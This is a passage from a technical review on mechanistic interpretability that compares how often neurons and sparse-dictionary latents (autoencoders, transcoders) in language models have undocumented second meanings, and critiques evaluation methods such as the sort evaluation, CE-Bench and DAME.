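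That may be right, but fewer false positives could also raise the scores. A detection score depends only on the product $p(t-f)$, where $p$ is the share of activating excerpts that the label covers, and $t$ and $f$ are the rates at which the scorer correctly and incorrectly marks an excerpt as matching the label. For Pythia-160M, this product is 0.40 for the autoencoder and 0.62 for the skip transcoder. A label that misses fewer senses would raise $p$. But Paulo and colleagues also found fewer false positives for transcoders, so part of the improvement comes from a lower $f$, which has nothing to do with missing senses.

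### The sort evaluation

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced the sort evaluation, a test that needs no labels. A language model acts as the judge. It sees excerpts that activate unit A and excerpts that activate unit B, then decides which of the two units another excerpt activates. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Anthropic designed the test to measure whether a unit has a single meaning and whether a judge can tell closely related units apart.

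It is less sensitive to second meanings than this purpose suggests. Suppose the judge sees ten excerpts for each unit, and each unit has $m$ equally common senses that the other lacks. A careful judge will assign the extra excerpt correctly if any of the ten from its unit shows the same sense, and will otherwise have to guess. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)^{10}$$

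| Senses per unit, $m$ | Accuracy of a careful judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 99.95% |
| 5 | 94.6% |
| 10 | 82.6% |
| 20 | 70.1% |
| 50 | 59.1% |

The judge only has to match a sentence about Los Angeles to another one about Los Angeles, even if the other excerpts mention Socrates, so units with two senses are almost indistinguishable from units with one.

Real judges may be less careful, partly because Anthropic's prompt includes the statement that "each neuron activates for a specific concept". A judge that took this literally might treat the Los Angeles excerpts as noise and guess whenever the extra excerpt mentioned the city. In the running example, Los Angeles makes up 10% of the strongest excerpts and 20% of all activating ones. On excerpts from this latent, such a judge would be right 95% of the time with top excerpts and 90% with excerpts from the whole range. A careful judge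 would be right about 98% of the time with top excerpts and 99% with excerpts from the whole range.

So a unit with a high score can still have a second meaning. A much lower score suggests that a unit has many meanings, or that its excerpts have no pattern the judge can recognise.

### Anthropic's comparison

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) applied the sort evaluation to neurons and transcoders in an 18-layer Anthropic research model. It also used a companion test, in which the judge sees two sentences that differ in one concept and predicts which one activates a unit.

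The comparison covered neurons, per-layer transcoders (the kind described so far), and cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Neuron activations below a threshold were set to zero, and many thresholds were tried. Cross-layer transcoders did best on every measure, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons at the best available trade-offs.

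Neurons became easier to interpret as the threshold rose, and at a high enough threshold they scored about as well as the smallest dictionaries. But a higher threshold also removes more of what the MLP block adds to the residual stream, so the remaining neurons reproduce the model's behaviour less well. The comparison therefore shows that neurons are worse at being interpretable while also reproducing the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that their strongest activations are harder to interpret.

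### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin, one of the researchers behind the 2025 comparison of transcoders and autoencoders, has since made a much stronger case for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, study models whose neurons multiply two weighted sums:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$$

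When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so $a \approx gu$, and the input direction that raises $a$ fastest is $u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$. If $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, this direction is close to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. These two directions are roughly perpendicular, so a neuron's positive and negative poles respond to quite different inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the poles as separate units and keep only the $k$ most active neurons in a layer on each token, with $k$ usually 32, 64 or 128.

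Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles as separate units removes one source of second meanings by definition. If the positive pole responds to rivers and the negative pole to chess openings, the neuron becomes two units with one meaning each. A public label for the whole neuron may still mention only one of those meanings.

For the sort evaluation, Shabalin and Piotrowski used layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and a transcoder for that layer from Gemma Scope 2, Google's newer public collection. They gave the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten excerpts for each unit. When these were the excerpts that activated the unit most strongly, neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents. When they instead drew one excerpt from each tenth of the activation range, neurons scored noticeably lower than latents.

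They conclude that neurons are polysemantic over a broad range of activations but can have a single meaning in their strongest activations. The sort evaluation supports only part of this. Units with two senses can easily pass it, so a good score on top examples doesn't show that a neuron's strong activations have one meaning. The drop in score under quantile sampling could come from a growing number of senses or from weak activations that fit no describable sense. Either way, a label written from a neuron's top examples will describe the neuron's weaker activations less well than a transcoder latent's label describes the latent's weaker activations.

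### Groups within one neuron's activations

To find out what the broader range contains, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 50 random neurons from the same layer and collected up to 4,096 of each neuron's strongest activations in a million tokens. They used k-means to divide each neuron's activations into 16 groups based on which other neurons in the layer were active on the same token. A judge then saw ten excerpts from each of two groups and assigned another excerpt to one of them.

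The judge was right 93.3% of the time. It did about as well on groups formed with latents from one of the paper's own transcoders (93.7%), but less well on groups formed with two Gemma Scope transcoders (87.0% and 79.3%). A random division would give about 50%, so the groups differ in ways the judge can recognise.

The groups that the judge tells apart need not be unrelated senses. A cutlery neuron would also pass the judge's test if its groups were knives and forks. K-means produces 16 groups for every neuron, just as PRISM's version always produced five, and the groups may differ only in the surrounding text. The 93.3% figure is the judge's accuracy at telling groups apart. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not report what share of neurons have several senses.

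In a second version of the test, the judge saw excerpts that activated the four other neurons most closely associated with each group, instead of excerpts from the group itself. Its accuracy was still 76.4% for the k-means groups. This is evidence that the surrounding neurons help distinguish the different things a neuron responds to, as superposition predicts.

Their most detailed example starts with Gemma 3 4B translating the Russian word for "red". Layer 22 appears to have no neuron dedicated to the colour. Three neurons with broader or mixed responses are active instead:

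| Neuron | What activates it |
|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", "transparent", "clarity", "visible", "appearing", "display", "redirect" |
| 7405 | names of colours and the word "color" |
| 10102 | similar-sounding tokens such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

Neuron 5039 is a good test of what counts as a second meaning. The label "how things look" would cover red, transparent, visible and appearing, and arguably display. It wouldn't cover "redirect", which seems to share only letters with "red", or the neuron's responses to transparency in the sense of openness and fairness. The label "the colour red" would omit most of these responses, but a reader might still count only one or two unrelated senses rather than six.

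One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders separates these meanings better, with two latents that fire specifically on "red". Their output directions are approximately weighted sums of those of four neurons. For one latent, the weights are 0.68 for neuron 5039, 0.38 for neuron 7405, and 0.15 and 0.09 for two neurons associated with sounds or letters. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent's output direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. In effect, the latent combines a neuron that responds to "red" among other things with one that responds to colours, picking out the meaning they share.

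The Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer is less helpful because its closest match to neuron 5039 is a latent that also responds to both "red" and "transparent".

### Latents that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder direction is close to one of a neuron's two input directions and its decoder direction is close to the same neuron's output direction. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 for both comparisons. They found that neuron features are common.

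The table gives shares for eight of the 13 public transcoders examined. Each share uses the stricter threshold and is averaged over the second half of the model's layers.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of latents | Neuron features as a share of latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 55% |
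| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 34% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski summarise these results by saying that neuron features account for more than half of activations in late layers. At this threshold, that is true for seven of the 13 transcoders. The share for Gemma 3 27B reaches 82.8% with a threshold of 0.6, in a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Neuron features are usually a minority of the dictionary, but they fire on average more than ten times as often as other latents. Their share of activations is generally smaller in early layers, especially in the Gemma 3 models.

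Neuron features make up 7.2% of the dictionary in Gemma 3 4B but about half of the activations. If they have the same undocumented senses as their neurons, this would barely change the rate of such senses per latent, but it could account for much of the rate weighted by activations. Sparse autoencoders for MLP outputs may be affected less. In one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, latents that matched neurons accounted for 19.2% of activations, even at a looser threshold of 0.5.

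### Whether narrower firing removes a sense

A neuron feature does not exactly copy its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron feature fires 0.34 times as often as its matched neuron, if a neuron counts as firing when it is among the 32 most active on a token. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the feature as firing on a subset of the contexts that activate the neuron.

The ratio of 0.34 could arise whether or not the transcoder removes one of a neuron's senses. Suppose a neuron fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, and its matched latent fires a third as often. The latent might fire only where the neuron's activation is strongest, which would drop many weak activations but could keep both senses. Or it might fire on some mentions of Socrates and never on Los Angeles, in which case the transcoder has removed a sense.

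Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how well a neuron's activation predicts whether its matched latent fires. They sampled 301 matched pairs from seven layers, including some with quite different encoder directions. The median AUC was 0.977, but 29% of pairs, mostly those with poorly matched encoders, had an AUC below 0.7. For pairs with an encoder similarity of at least 0.85, the median was about 0.998.

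A high AUC doesn't prove that a well-matched latent is simply its neuron with a higher cut-off. For example, a neuron might fire on 300 of 100,000 tokens, 200 of them mentions of Socrates and 100 mentions of Los Angeles. The latent might fire on only the 100 mentions of Los Angeles, even though every mention of Socrates activates the neuron more strongly. The neuron's activation would still rank those 100 tokens above 99,700 of the 99,900 on which the latent is silent, giving an AUC of 0.998. The latent would have lost the neuron's strongest and most common sense, but the AUC would stay high because nearly all the other tokens activate neither unit.

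If a latent's encoder has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the neuron's input direction, its component perpendicular to that direction is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the encoder's length. At $c = 0.6$ this factor is 0.8, so the latent depends more on other information than on what the neuron detects, and it could easily exclude one of the neuron's senses. At $c = 0.95$ the factor is 0.31, so the latent is much less able to separate two senses that activate the neuron equally. The closest matches therefore probably lose mainly weak activations, while looser ones may lose whole senses.

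Removing weak activations can remove a sense whose activations are always weak. But a higher cut-off would leave both senses in place if their activations are similar, as Haider and colleagues mostly found for the categories in Llama. The Gemma Scope latent that responds to both "red" and "transparent" seems to be an example of this.

Describing a latent's firings as a subset is also only approximately correct. The matched neuron's median rank in its layer is 12 for the most active latent on a token and about 250 for the 32nd most active. Many neuron features therefore fire on tokens where their neuron is outside the top 32, and some of those tokens may add meanings that the neuron's strongest activations lack.

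Settling the question would require taking tokens that activate a neuron equally strongly and checking whether its latent fires on only one of the two senses. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not run this test across neuron features.

### Two-word phrases

Gurnee and colleagues found that early-layer neurons could detect a phrase such as "social security" while also firing on many unrelated phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended that work to 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they collected 1,600 examples that contained it and 1,600 that contained only one of its words. They then found the single unit in the first six layers that best distinguished the two sets.

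A unit can do this well and still respond mainly to something else, so they also searched a large sample of web text for the excerpt that activated the unit most strongly and checked whether it contained the phrase.

| Units | Strongest excerpt contains the phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder latents | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka transcoder latents | 21.7% |
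| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary transcoder latents | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron that best detected a phrase almost never had that phrase in its strongest excerpt, so a label based on that excerpt would usually miss the phrase. The test doesn't show whether the next few excerpts would reveal the phrase, or whether the phrase and the strongest excerpt are related more broadly. Still, many of these phrases are probably undocumented meanings of the neurons that detect them.

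The transcoder's 75.6% is good evidence that its latents can isolate phrases that neurons don't. But the test chooses the best latent for each phrase and checks only its strongest excerpt, so the figure doesn't show that three-quarters of latents have one meaning. The result also depends on how the transcoder was trained. Qwen's ordinary transcoder reached only 2.6%, although it distinguished the phrases about as well as the Matryoshka version, which is trained so that smaller parts of the dictionary must work on their own.

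Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 small MLP blocks, called routed experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. Together they have 90,112 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. More neurons leave more room for specialised ones, which may be why 20.1% of the chosen neurons had the phrase in their strongest excerpt. The layer also has a shared expert that is active on every token, and the rate for its neurons was only 0.9%. The advantage over dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, therefore seems to come from the routed experts. These results cover only the early layers of one mixture-of-experts model.

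### Neurons and dictionaries as working units

The strongest argument for neurons is that they belong to the model, while latents belong to an approximation of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that neurons can also give compact explanations. They asked how few units Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". For a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured

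$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's average preference for the right verb form over the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. About 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1, roughly matching circuits built from autoencoder latents. Some earlier work reached a more pessimistic conclusion because it used coordinates of the MLP block's output as "neurons", and circuits of those coordinates needed to be about 100 times larger.

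Arora and colleagues also criticise the comparison in *Circuit Tracing* because it tested neurons only after removing their weaker activations. *Circuit Tracing* does not report what happens when its method uses the model's unmodified neurons in place of latents.

Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that were important for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful automated labels and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer, usually in the way the group's name suggested. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made most answers name the state instead of its capital.

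These experiments show that neurons can help explain a particular answer, but they don't test whether a neuron has other meanings in other texts. A neuron that promoted state capitals here and chess openings in other texts would give the same results. The selected labels are incomplete even for this prompt. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a label that refers mainly to Houston, which is too narrow because the neuron also responds to Dallas. One in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un", which may describe a related pattern of sounds or spelling, or may omit an unrelated sense.

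Shabalin and Piotrowski add evidence that many transcoder latents don't reflect what the MLP block computes. They compared how small input changes affect the outputs of the block and the transcoder. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and only 0.05 for the remaining latents. A latent outside the neuron features may therefore have a clear meaning but be of little help in explaining how the model works.

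Whether such latents are arbitrary is less certain. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two Top-K transcoders with about 260,000 latents from different random starting points, about 62% of the latents that appeared in both were neuron features. But with another common design, about 67,000 latents recurred and only about 13,000 latents were neuron features, so most of the recurring latents must represent something else.

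The evidence on second meanings favors dictionary latents over neurons. Latents score higher when excerpts come from the whole activation range, and the best latents isolate phrases that neurons in dense models mix with other things. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons detected broader concepts better than single latents did in 70 to 87 of 113 classification tasks, depending on the model. This is weak evidence that neurons have a single meaning, because in their phrase test neurons could detect a phrase well without representing it cleanly.

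The practical difficulty with using neurons is their weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 neurons per token, which is 0.6% of a layer in Gemma 3 4B. On their own, these neurons reproduce the model's behaviour poorly. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction for each layer, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders. However, the training directly rewarded this closeness, and the public transcoders apparently had no such adjustment. inneratom-ai found that without a correction, Gemma 3 models need more than a fifth of their neurons on each token to keep their loss close to normal. Labels that describe only a neuron's strongest activations would leave much of that activity unexplained.

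## Dictionary size, sparsity and heavily used latents

The number of latents in a dictionary and the number that can be active at once both affect whether a latent mixes meanings. If a layer represents 100,000 concepts and a dictionary has 16,000 latents, either most concepts have no latent or some latents cover several concepts. Training favours whichever arrangement reconstructs the layer better, which can mean merging two concepts that often occur together rather than leaving one out. In 2025, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this merging feature hedging and attributed it to correlations between concepts.

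### Two concepts and one latent

Suppose a layer represents only weddings and churches, as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the dictionary has a single latent. Let $p_w$ be the fraction of tokens whose context involves only a wedding, $p_c$ the fraction with only a church, and $p_{wc}$ the fraction with both, and let weddings be the more common concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) gives the reconstruction error on each token in such cases as the number of concepts the dictionary leaves out plus the number it wrongly adds.

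A latent that represents only weddings leaves out every church, so its average error is $p_c + p_{wc}$. A latent that fires when both concepts are present, and writes both directions, leaves out only the weddings and churches that occur alone, so its average error is $p_w + p_c$. Merging therefore gives the lower error when $p_{wc} > p_w$, that is, when more than half of the wedding tokens also involve a church.

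The merged latent has the same error whether it fires on either concept or only when both are present. When one concept appears alone, a latent that fires on either wrongly adds the absent concept, while a latent that needs both leaves out the present one. The difference matters for labelling because a latent that needs both has one describable meaning, "church weddings", while a latent that fires on either has two.

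Real latents have graded activations, which makes the second kind more likely. Suppose the latent reads and writes along one direction, at an angle $\theta$ from weddings towards churches, with no bias or threshold. Its activation is $\cos\theta$ on a wedding, $\sin\theta$ on a church, and the sum of the two when both are present. The error is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{wc}}{p_w - p_c}$$

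The frequencies below are invented.

| Wedding only | Church only | Both | Activation on both | On a wedding alone | On a church alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.41 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

In the second row, an all-or-nothing latent would work better if it represented weddings alone, but the graded latent still tilts substantially towards churches. Any co-occurrence of the two concepts tilts it at least a little. The strongest activations come from tokens with both concepts, so a labeller who saw only top examples would probably write "church weddings" and miss the weddings in registry offices and the churches in travel guides.

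It is debatable whether that label omits an *unrelated* sense. Concepts that often occur together tend to share a subject, so hedging should produce pairs like weddings and churches more often than pairs like dice and poetry.

Mencattini and colleagues argue that correlation is the wrong explanation, because the inequality depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on whether they do so more often than chance. If two independent concepts are each present on 60% of tokens, both are present on 36% and each is alone on 24%, so the inequality favors merging even though the concepts are uncorrelated. But for rare concepts the two explanations nearly agree, because merging requires a strong correlation. If each concept is present on 1% of tokens, they must occur together on more than 0.5%, which is fifty times the rate expected by chance.

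### Splitting and absorption

A wider dictionary can give weddings and churches separate latents. It can also divide a single concept into narrower ones, which is called splitting. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, where some latents promote tokens that begin with "b" and others promote tokens that begin with "br". Each narrower latent needs a narrower label, but splitting does not give it a second meaning.

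Absorption is harder to see. Zhang and Wang describe it as a latent for a general concept failing to fire on specific cases that other latents cover. Suppose cities occur on 1% of tokens and Paris on 0.05%. With separate latents for "city" and "Paris", each mention of Paris activates both, and the two latents add 0.0105 to the dictionary's L0. If the Paris latent writes both the city and Paris directions and the city latent does not fire on Paris, the reconstruction is equally good and they add only 0.0100. Any pressure to keep few latents active favours the second arrangement.

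The label "cities" is then too broad, and the correct one is "cities other than Paris". Someone using the latent to find mentions of cities would miss Paris. The label's fault is that it omits an exception, not a second meaning. "Paris" remains a good label for the other latent.

Zhang and Wang also describe *sharding*, in which latents with almost the same output fire in different contexts. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". On a sample of held-out text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. When Zhang and Wang added each latent's output direction to the model on 18 prompts such as "His ultimate", both made "aim" more likely by similar amounts. The labels "the" and "possessives" would correctly describe what the latents fire on but omit their shared effect, much as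 the label of the John neuron in Llama did.

Among pairs of latents with similar output directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, compared with 80% of matched pairs with dissimilar output directions. Any two sparse latents can be expected to fire mostly in separate places, so the 21.5% figure doesn't show that sharding is common.

### The cost of one meaning per latent

Hedging and absorption both save something, either reconstruction error or active latents. Mencattini and colleagues turn this into a general result about three quantities. The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, the same as L0. The distortion $D$ is the mean squared reconstruction error. Polysemanticity, $P$, measures how far each latent's direction lies from the nearest concept:

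$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\, c_{i\ell}^2\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the width and $c_{i\ell}$ is the cosine similarity between latent $i$ and concept $\ell$. $P$ is 0 if every latent points along a single concept. A latent halfway between two concepts contributes 0.5.

This differs from counting senses. The Paris latent that also writes "city" contributes 0.5 because it lies halfway between two concepts, even though "Paris" describes everything that activates it.

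Their first theorem concerns the lowest rate that a dictionary can achieve within limits on the other two quantities:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf\{R : D \le D_0,\ P \le P_0\}$$

This rate never rises when $P_0$ rises. A looser limit on mixing admits every dictionary that the stricter limit admitted, and perhaps others, so the lowest achievable rate can only fall or stay the same. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, but it leaves open whether a stricter limit raises the rate at all.

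To find the size of the cost, they assume that the concepts are at right angles, that the autoencoder has no biases, and that each latent's direction is a plain sum of concepts, with no fractions. They also assume that a latent with one meaning reads and writes along the same direction, which they prove loses no generality. Each time such a latent fires, it adds one to the rate and removes one from the error. For any dictionary without mixing, therefore,

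$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,|S|$$

where $|S|$ is the number of concepts present on a token. In the first row of the wedding table, $\mathbb{E}|S|$ is 0.01 + 0.005 + 2 × 0.015 = 0.045. A merged latent that fires only when both concepts are present has a rate of 0.015 and an error of 0.015, a total of only 0.030. Without mixing, a dictionary needs both latents to get the error that low, and its rate is then 0.045, three times as high.

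Their second theorem generalises this example. It assumes that mixing helps, meaning that within a limit of $k$ active latents, no unmixed dictionary matches the error of the best mixed one. Any unmixed dictionary that does match that error then has a rate of at least $\mathbb{E}|S| - \delta$, which is greater than $k$, where $\delta$ is the largest error among the unmixed dictionaries that match.

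Whether mixing helps depends on how often concepts co-occur. With three concepts, two latents and both allowed to be active, a dictionary for concepts $j$ and $k$ loses to one that merges $i$ with $j$ and keeps $k$ separate exactly when

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. Similar inequalities determine when it is best to have one latent for a pair of concepts and a fallback latent for one of the two. Mencattini and colleagues call this arrangement splitting, although it also fits Zhang and Wang's description of absorption. It can be optimal even in a narrow dictionary, whereas earlier work linked splitting to wide ones.

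To check this experimentally, they trained Top-K autoencoders on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, varying $k$ from 1 to 8 and adding penalties for mixing. Dictionaries with less mixing had higher error at a given $k$, or needed more active latents at a given error. Twenty directions can't all be at right angles in six dimensions, so the trade-off held without the assumption that concept directions are orthogonal, at least on artificial data.

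Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without a tradeoff requires changing the training data, not the architecture. This conclusion follows only if the dictionary's width is fixed. Adding a second latent removes the reason to merge weddings and churches into one, unless the dictionary allows only one active latent per token. Even then, three latents (weddings alone, churches alone and both) reconstruct everything perfectly. The third counts as mixed under $P$, but "church weddings" is a complete label for it. Extreme sparsity in a wide dictionary may therefore produce more latents for combinations of concepts than latents with unrelated senses.

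### Whether wider dictionaries do better in practice

In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) tested autoencoders with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They used GPT-4.1 to write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. The stories in each pair describe opposite versions of the same subject, such as an immensely powerful computer and a device that can't add two numbers.

For each pair, a program averages every latent's activation over each story, giving vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$. The contrastive score is the largest difference for any latent, and the independence score is the largest departure of $V_1 + V_2$ from its average over all pairs. The final score is

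$$\max|V_1 - V_2| + \max|(V_1+V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}| - 0.25 \times \text{sparsity}$$

(The formula omits a rescaling step.) The score rose with each increase in width across 15 JumpReLU autoencoders, which use a learned activation threshold, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Gulko and colleagues say this supports the view that autoencoders need many latents to resolve polysemanticity.

The CE-Bench score is weak evidence that wider dictionaries have purer latents, because each part of the score depends on the single most responsive latent. A maximum over 65,000 latents will tend to exceed a maximum over 4,000 even if no latent is any purer. The widest dictionaries also had the lowest sparsity term and so the smallest penalty. CE-Bench also does not count a latent's meanings. A latent that separates powerful computers from useless ones might respond equally well to chess openings, and the stories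 would not reveal it.

Other results on real models are just as indirect. SAEBench is a public collection of autoencoders and test scores that includes the same three widths. Zhang and Wang found that its autoencoders with better reconstruction tended to have lower automated interpretability scores, with a correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 at the smallest width. This fits the idea that narrow dictionaries have to trade off reconstruction against interpretability.

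Mencattini and colleagues used SAEBench to test the scores themselves. They reason that a dictionary with fewer active latents and lower error than another should be more polysemantic, and that a good score should reflect this. Automated interpretability scores gave the opposite ranking in 89% of such pairs among Top-K autoencoders for Gemma and in 99% among ReLU ones, so they judge automated interpretability an unreliable measure of polysemanticity.

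I̶n̶ fact there may be a simpler explanation.

At a given width, dictionaries with fewer active latents usually have higher error, so most pairs in which one dictionary has both fewer active latents and lower error probably differ in width. The theorem applies to the best possible dictionary of a fixed width, so it doesn't predict that a wide dictionary will be more mixed than a narrow one. The result may show only that labels for wider dictionaries score better. Fereidouni and colleagues' separability scores don't resolve this either, because their main comparison varied width and sparsity together.

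### Latents that carry most of the activation

An average over latents can hide problems in the few that do most of the work. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders, sampling over 28,000 latents, and grouped the latents by dominance. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $x$, its dominance on that token is its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}, \qquad \bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x[\rho_i(x)]$$

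The averages $\bar\rho_i$ sum to 1 over the dictionary. If $u_i$ is 1 for latents with an undocumented sense and 0 for the others, $\sum_i \bar\rho_i u_i$ is another undocumented rate weighted by use, and it reflects how strongly a latent fires as well as how often. Nobody has the values of $u_i$ needed to calculate it.

In the median autoencoder, the ten latents that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on a token, and in some autoencoders they account for over 30%. This share, called dominance, was usually higher in sparser autoencoders. Zhang and Wang find this surprising, but part of the increase occurs because fewer active latents share the activation. If 20 latents are active instead of 100, the average share of an active latent rises from 1% to 5%.

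Their test, DAME, asks whether a label predicts how strongly a latent fires:

1. The program discards latents that fire in fewer than 80 text sequences, sorts the rest into four quarters by dominance, and samples 20 from each quarter.
2. Mistral-7B, a small open model, reads the 20 sequences that activate a latent most and writes one sentence of at most 15 words.
3. The same model reads the label and three other excerpts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ranks them. It does this 20 times per latent.

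The score is the share of questions answered with the entire order correct. Guessing would score 1/6, or about 17%. The most dominant quarter averaged 61.8%, and the other three quarters averaged 64.1%. The most dominant quarter scored lower than the others in 65.2% of autoencoders, compared with about half expected by chance.

The table gives the scores for each type of autoencoder. BatchTopK applies the Top-K limit across a batch of tokens, P-anneal changes the sparsity penalty during training, and Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

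| Type | Median L0 | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 49 | 61.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.9% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 100 | 59.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 61.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 66.5% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 292 | 67.1% | 67.4% | 71.0% | 72.3% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 354 | 60.5% | 60.8% | 61.9% | 62.1% | −1.1 |
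| JumpReLU | 682 | 58.7% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 58.0% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 1,383 | 60.8% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 60.6% | +1.7 |

The gap is not statistically significant for JumpReLU or Gated autoencoders. Zhang and Wang suggest that these were not sparse enough, since the median Gated autoencoder had more active latents than the layer has coordinates. The gap shrinks almost steadily as L0 rises in the table. But they still found significant deficits in 50 to 68% of autoencoders within narrower bands of L0, so sparsity probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

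The gap between dominant latents and the rest also depends on the base model. Dominant latents scored 6.3 points lower than the others in SAEBench's autoencoders for Pythia, but 2.7 points higher in those Zhang and Wang trained for GPT-2 Small.

### What a low ranking score means

A missing sense would lower a DAME score. Take the latent that fires on Socrates and Los Angeles, and suppose that each of the high and medium excerpts has a probability $q$ of being about Los Angeles, while the low one mentions neither. The label "Socrates or Los Angeles" identifies the two active excerpts but not their order, so the judge gets the whole ranking right half the time. With the label "mentions of Socrates", the expected score is

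$$\frac{1-q}{2} + \frac{q^2}{6}$$

At $q = 0.2$, this is about 41%, a loss of 9 points. The average gap of 2.3 points could therefore arise if a quarter of dominant latents had labels that missed such a sense and no other latents did.

It could also arise without any missing senses. In this example even a complete label scores only 50%, because it leaves out which mentions activate the latent most. One dominant latent with a label about XML tags and their attributes scored 0%, although that label describes a single coherent subject. Such labels were common among the low-scoring dominant latents. Zhang and Wang say that the score measures how well a label predicts activation, not how many concepts a latent has.

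On two autoencoders where DAME found gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points, an ordinary yes-or-no test of the same latents found almost none, with dominant latents scoring 0.1 and 0.4 points higher. A label that omits a sense should lose points on a yes-or-no test too, so the gaps seem to come more from the difficulty of predicting activation strength than from missing senses, though two autoencoders are a small sample.

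The other check varied the length of labels. If dominant latents had second senses that didn't fit into 15 words, longer labels should help them most. Across 28 autoencoders, the gap was 4.5 points with a 15-word limit, 4.1 with 30 words and 4.8 with 60. Longer labels helped all latents slightly. However, extra words can't help if the 20 top examples never show the second sense.

Dominant latents also fire more often, which could make their excerpts harder to rank. When Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing frequencies, the gap remained at about 2 points. It also remained when they replaced Mistral with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On six autoencoders, the gap was 11.3 points when Mistral both wrote and judged the labels, 3.3 when GPT-5.6 Sol only wrote them, 4.0 when it only judged them, and 18.8 when it did both. The direction of the gap looks fairly robust, but its size depends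 heavily on the models used to measure it.

### Known concepts and larger models

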